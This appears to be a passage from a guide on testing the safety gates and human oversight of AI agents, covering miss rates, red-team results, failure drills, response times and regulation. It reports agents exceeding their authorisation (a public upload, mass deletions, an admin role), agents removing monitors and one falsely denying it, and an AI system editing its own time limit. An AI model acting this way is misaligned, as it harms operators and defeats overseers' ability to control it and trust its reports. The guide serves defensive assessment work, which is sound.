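To measure the miss rate, a tester plants dangerous actions among ordinary ones and counts how many of the planted ones the gate allows. The test must be set up so that an allowed action does no damage. Anthropic's study of human approvers changed only the text of the permission prompt, so approving it never ran the dangerous command. To test a payment gate, the tester can send approved payments to a simulated bank.

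Real incidents are a good source of test cases. Anthropic describes three actions that auto mode blocked on the company's own systems:

- After an upload to an internal drive failed, Claude tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site.
- During a long session, it tried to stop processes across about 2,000 groups of running programs and had queued deletions that would have destroyed hundreds of processors' worth of training work.
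- When someone asked for read-only access to billing, it chose a role with full administrative control.

Each of these grew out of ordinary work. They therefore test whether the gate recognises overeagerness, which an obvious theft wouldn't.

The tester should report the miss rate separately for each kind of action. Suppose a test contains 95 obvious thefts and five actions that go beyond what the user authorised. A gate that catches every theft but misses the other five has an overall miss rate of only 5%, although it can't detect when an agent exceeds its authorisation.

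### Attacks the developer hasn't studied

Planted actions test a gate against known dangers, whereas red-teamers look for new ways to defeat it. If they give the developer every attack they find, the developer can block those attacks without making the gate any better at recognising others. Red-teamers therefore hold out some attacks and use them only to test the revised gate.

Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested auto mode in a two-week exercise in 2026 by inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. The attacks covered broad failures, data leaks and safety-related threats. Apollo gave Anthropic a set of successful attacks, and Anthropic improved the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about its surroundings, such as whether a code repository was public. Apollo then tested the classifier on a separate set of attacks that Anthropic never received.

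On that held-out set, the new classifier caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, but it missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Across the shared and held-out sets combined, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

The held-out result is the better evidence, because part of the overall fall in the miss rate comes from attacks Anthropic had studied. Anthropic doesn't give a miss rate for the held-out set, but we can make a rough estimate from the other figures. If the old classifier missed 120 of 1,000 held-out attacks, the new one would still miss about 60 of them. It would also miss about 18 of the 880 that the old one caught, for a total of 78, or 7.8%. The improvement therefore seems to extend to new attacks, although only of the kinds Apollo tried.

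The 18 new misses are a reason to rerun old tests after every change to a gate. Anthropic warns against treating 7% as the miss rate in ordinary use, because Apollo designed the attacks to find weaknesses.

### What zero failures prove

Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to test auto mode against prompt injection. The testers wrote 72 scenarios and did not show them to Anthropic. In each one, a successful attack would have caused irreversible harm, such as fraud or the theft of sensitive data. The testers ran each scenario ten times against Claude Fable 5, ten against Opus 5 and ten against Sonnet 5. None of the 720 attempts against each model succeeded.

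Zero successes don't prove that the success rate is zero. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, the chance of no successes in n attempts is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

With n = 720, the bound is about 0.4%. But ten runs of one scenario use the same attack on the same task, so they may nearly always give the same result. If they do, the test contains only 72 independent results, and the bound rises to about 4%. That increase moves the bound down from level 2 to level 1 on the scale for industrial protective functions.

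The right figure is probably between the two, depending on how similar the repeated runs are. Repeating a scenario is still useful, because an attack that works one time in ten has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten runs. But a tester who has 720 runs and wants a low bound should write more scenarios and repeat each one fewer times.

Testing alone can't establish the very low miss rates that irreversible actions need. Confirming the 0.03% miss rate calculated earlier for a company with ten dangerous actions a day would require the gate to catch about 10,000 independent dangerous actions without a miss. A cap on the loss, or a way to undo it, is much easier to verify.

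The Trajectory Labs result also provides little evidence about the gate itself, because the models resisted almost every attack on their own, leaving the gate almost nothing to stop. With auto mode off and no other safeguards, 0.09% of attacks succeeded on average against Anthropic's latest models. If that average covers the same three models, that is about two successes in 2,160 attempts.

The same attacks succeeded more often against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, at 19.03% with full access and 5.83% with auto-review. The auto-review gate therefore stopped roughly two-thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. OpenAI has since released a newer version of auto-review. An assessor measuring a gate should send it dangerous actions directly, as Apollo did, whether or not the agent would have proposed them.

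The 0.4% and 4% bounds apply only to attacks like the ones in the test, which the testers had optimised against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and not against this gate. A determined attacker can try many versions against a copy of the current product and keep only one that works. A stronger test would give outside testers the current gate, a description of its rules and a fixed amount of time. The published results should then include how much effort the first successful attack took.

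Such testing can endanger outsiders, as the AI Security Institute's did in July 2026. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), a guide from the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA, recommends testing controls with both people and AI systems before deployment. It advises using AI systems for these tests only where actions outside the intended scope couldn't harm critical systems.

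### When the gate is down

In a failure drill, the overseer disables the gate and records what happens to the actions waiting for it. The drill should include a crash, a lost network connection and more requests than the gate can handle. Irreversible actions should wait in every case.

The drill should involve the staff as well as the software. If the payment gate fails on the day salaries are due, someone may make the payments from a personal login. A written emergency procedure that requires a second person's approval and a record of each payment is safer than improvising.

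A gate that is silently off is more dangerous than one that crashes, because work continues and nobody notices. Agents can cause this themselves. Kovacs (2026) reports in *OpenAI Agents Silenced Security Team Alerts, Removed Misalignment Monitor* that coding agents in two incidents inside OpenAI read routine instructions as permission to weaken the monitoring, and that one falsely denied having removed a monitor. An overseer therefore shouldn't rely on an agent to say whether its gate is running.

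A regular test action gives better evidence. Every hour, a separate program could submit a $1 payment to an unapproved account that the company owns, which the gate should block. If the payment goes through, or no record of a block appears within a few minutes, the program suspends the agent's access to the bank. The gate could then be off for little more than an hour before somebody knows. The test would not detect a gate that still blocks this simple payment but has become worse at harder cases.

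The tester should also try to change the gate's rules, logs and settings from the agent's account. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, a Data & Society report, Passi and Singh (2026) describe Sakana AI's tests of its AI Scientist, a system for automating research. When experiments ran past their time limit, the system tried to extend the limit by editing the code that set it, instead of making the experiments faster.

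### Response time

The last test is whether someone can notice a harmful action, decide what to do, and stop or reverse it within U, the time during which its effect can still be undone. The same condition applies to a payment hold. The response time should be measured from the action, not the alert, because the time before anyone notices can be the longest part. In July 2026, the AI Security Institute isolated its machines within an hour of the alert, but the activity had begun days earlier.

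The assessor should compare U with the slowest drill, because an average can hide failures. Suppose a payment can be cancelled for four hours, nine drills take 20 minutes each, and a tenth, late on a Saturday, takes 14 hours. The average is only 1.7 hours, but one drill in ten failed, and an attacker could choose to act on a Saturday night. Some drills should therefore take place without warning at night, on weekends and on holidays.

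The drill should also include a payment request that the bank has already accepted, since revoking the agent's credential won't cancel it. Staff need to practise checking with the bank whether a payment went through and cancelling it there if they can.

When U is effectively zero, as for an instant payment or a published secret, only the gate can prevent the harm.

### What regulators and standards bodies ask for

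Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, guard against relying on it too much, override its output and bring it to a safe stop. High-risk uses include screening job applicants and assessing people's creditworthiness. An agent that only pays company invoices would normally fall outside these rules.

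Article 14 doesn't apply yet. It was due to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026, but an amending law postponed it. That law took effect on 27 July, according to the law firm Cooley. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new date as 2 December 2027 for systems listed in the Act's Annex III, which covers uses such as hiring and credit. The rules for AI built into regulated products, such as machinery, apply from 2 August 2028, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026.

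Companies also have little official guidance on what would satisfy the requirement. The Act presumes that a system complies if it follows a harmonised European standard. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by late October 2026 they had published only one such standard, on quality management.

*Article 14 at runtime*, a post on a European Commission discussion forum, argues that oversight of agents needs evidence for every consequential action, including the decision and the reason for it. The post also promotes a tool for producing this evidence. Remy Wehrung, a commenter, objects that the organisation should first justify giving an agent permission to read, export and delete data together. An assessor needs both, because action logs show what the agent did and justifying each permission helps limit the violations it could commit. Neither argument is an official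 reading of the law.

The October 2026 guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA is voluntary but more specific. It recommends limiting agents' access, mapping unauthorised communication channels and sending necessary network traffic through a monitored gateway. It also calls for regular drills, partnerships with outside auditors and ways to block an agent quickly. It says to expect agents to frequently find and exploit mistakes in organisations' security settings. Johnson (2026) describes it in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* as the US government's most detailed guidance on securing the environments where developers test models.

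The guide is mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, though it says some practices may also apply to companies that deploy them. Its definition of a "control incident" covers only actions that neither the operator nor an attacker instructed. If a hidden instruction makes the invoice agent pay a thief, that payment wouldn't count. A company that uses this definition should count prompt injections separately, or it will undercount its incidents. The guide also defines near-misses, which are useful to record because they can reveal a weakness before anyone is harmed.

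In November, NIST (2026) published draft guidance on attacks against agents and ways to reduce them, open for comment until 18 December. It is also exploring standards for identifying agents and limiting their permissions. Pillsbury, another law firm, notes that NIST's frameworks aren't binding but often influence what supervisors and purchasers expect.

### Why a person in the loop is not enough

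A company that assigns someone to watch an agent and gives that person a stop button may still have little oversight if the person can't tell when to press it. Passi and Singh argue that intervention works only if the person understands the system, can observe what it is doing and has real control over it.

The records can be too long to be useful. In one study, five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages, totaling 7,230 words, to answer a simple question about the birthplaces of US presidents. Reading the messages at 240 words a minute would take about half an hour, probably longer than looking up the answer.

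Checking only the result can fail too. In the laboratory that Passi and Singh studied, researchers asked an agent to compare the speed of fruit flies with a light on and off. The agent used one fly to represent the whole group, when it should have calculated an average for each fly and then combined them. That fly was close to the group's average, so the answer passed the automatic check. The researchers discovered the error only when they reviewed how the agent had reached its answer. A gate would have had nothing to block, since the agent only analysed data and saved a file.

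More reliable agents may make the overseer's job harder, because people pay less attention when failures are rare. If something goes wrong, the person assigned to watch may take the blame for a failure they had no practical way to prevent. Passi and Singh therefore want organisations to specify who can stop an agent, revoke its credentials or demand that it redo its work. Those people need training and time set aside for the job. The organisation should also secure access to the supplier's incident records before it adopts the agent, while it can still refuse to buy.

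The report's evidence comes largely from one laboratory, and it doesn't measure how many more failures an organisation would catch by following this advice. But the advice fits Anthropic's experiment with human approvers. When assessors plant errors to test reviewers, they should also record whether the reviewers who noticed the errors had the authority to act.

### A checklist for assessors

An assessor should treat missing evidence as a failed item. The usual remedy for a failed item is to remove the related permission until somebody fixes the problem. Because agents, gates and tools change often, every result should include the versions tested, and a significant change to any of them should trigger a new test.

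| Question | Evidence that would satisfy it |
|---|---|
| What harm could the agent cause? | A dated list of effects, with the known routes to each, including people who act on the agent's messages |
| Can it cause any of these effects without the gate? | Failed attempts by every known route, and a month of actual effects matched to approvals |
| What could it do that it has never done? | A list of what each credential permits, with a reason for every permission |
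| Does the gate recognise dangerous actions? | Miss rates for each kind of action, with sample sizes and upper bounds, and a false-alarm rate from the organisation's own work |
| Does it recognise unfamiliar attacks? | Results from outside testers who held attacks back and also designed some for this gate |
| Do its limits cover many small actions? | A test in which several agents and sessions share one limit and can't exceed it |
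| Do approvals stay valid? | A test in which the recipient or price changes after approval and the gate stops the action |
| Could permitted choices reveal a secret? | Proof that the agent never receives the secret, or an upper limit on how much it could reveal while the secret matters |
| Can the agent change the gate? | Failed attempts from the agent's account to alter the rules, logs and settings |
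| What happens when the gate fails? | Drill records showing that irreversible actions wait, and that staff soon notice a gate that is silently off |
| Can someone stop the agent in time? | Timed drills, including nights and weekends, in which even the slowest response beats the time available to undo the effect |
| Can the people in charge do their job? | Named people with the authority, training and time to act, and their results on planted errors |
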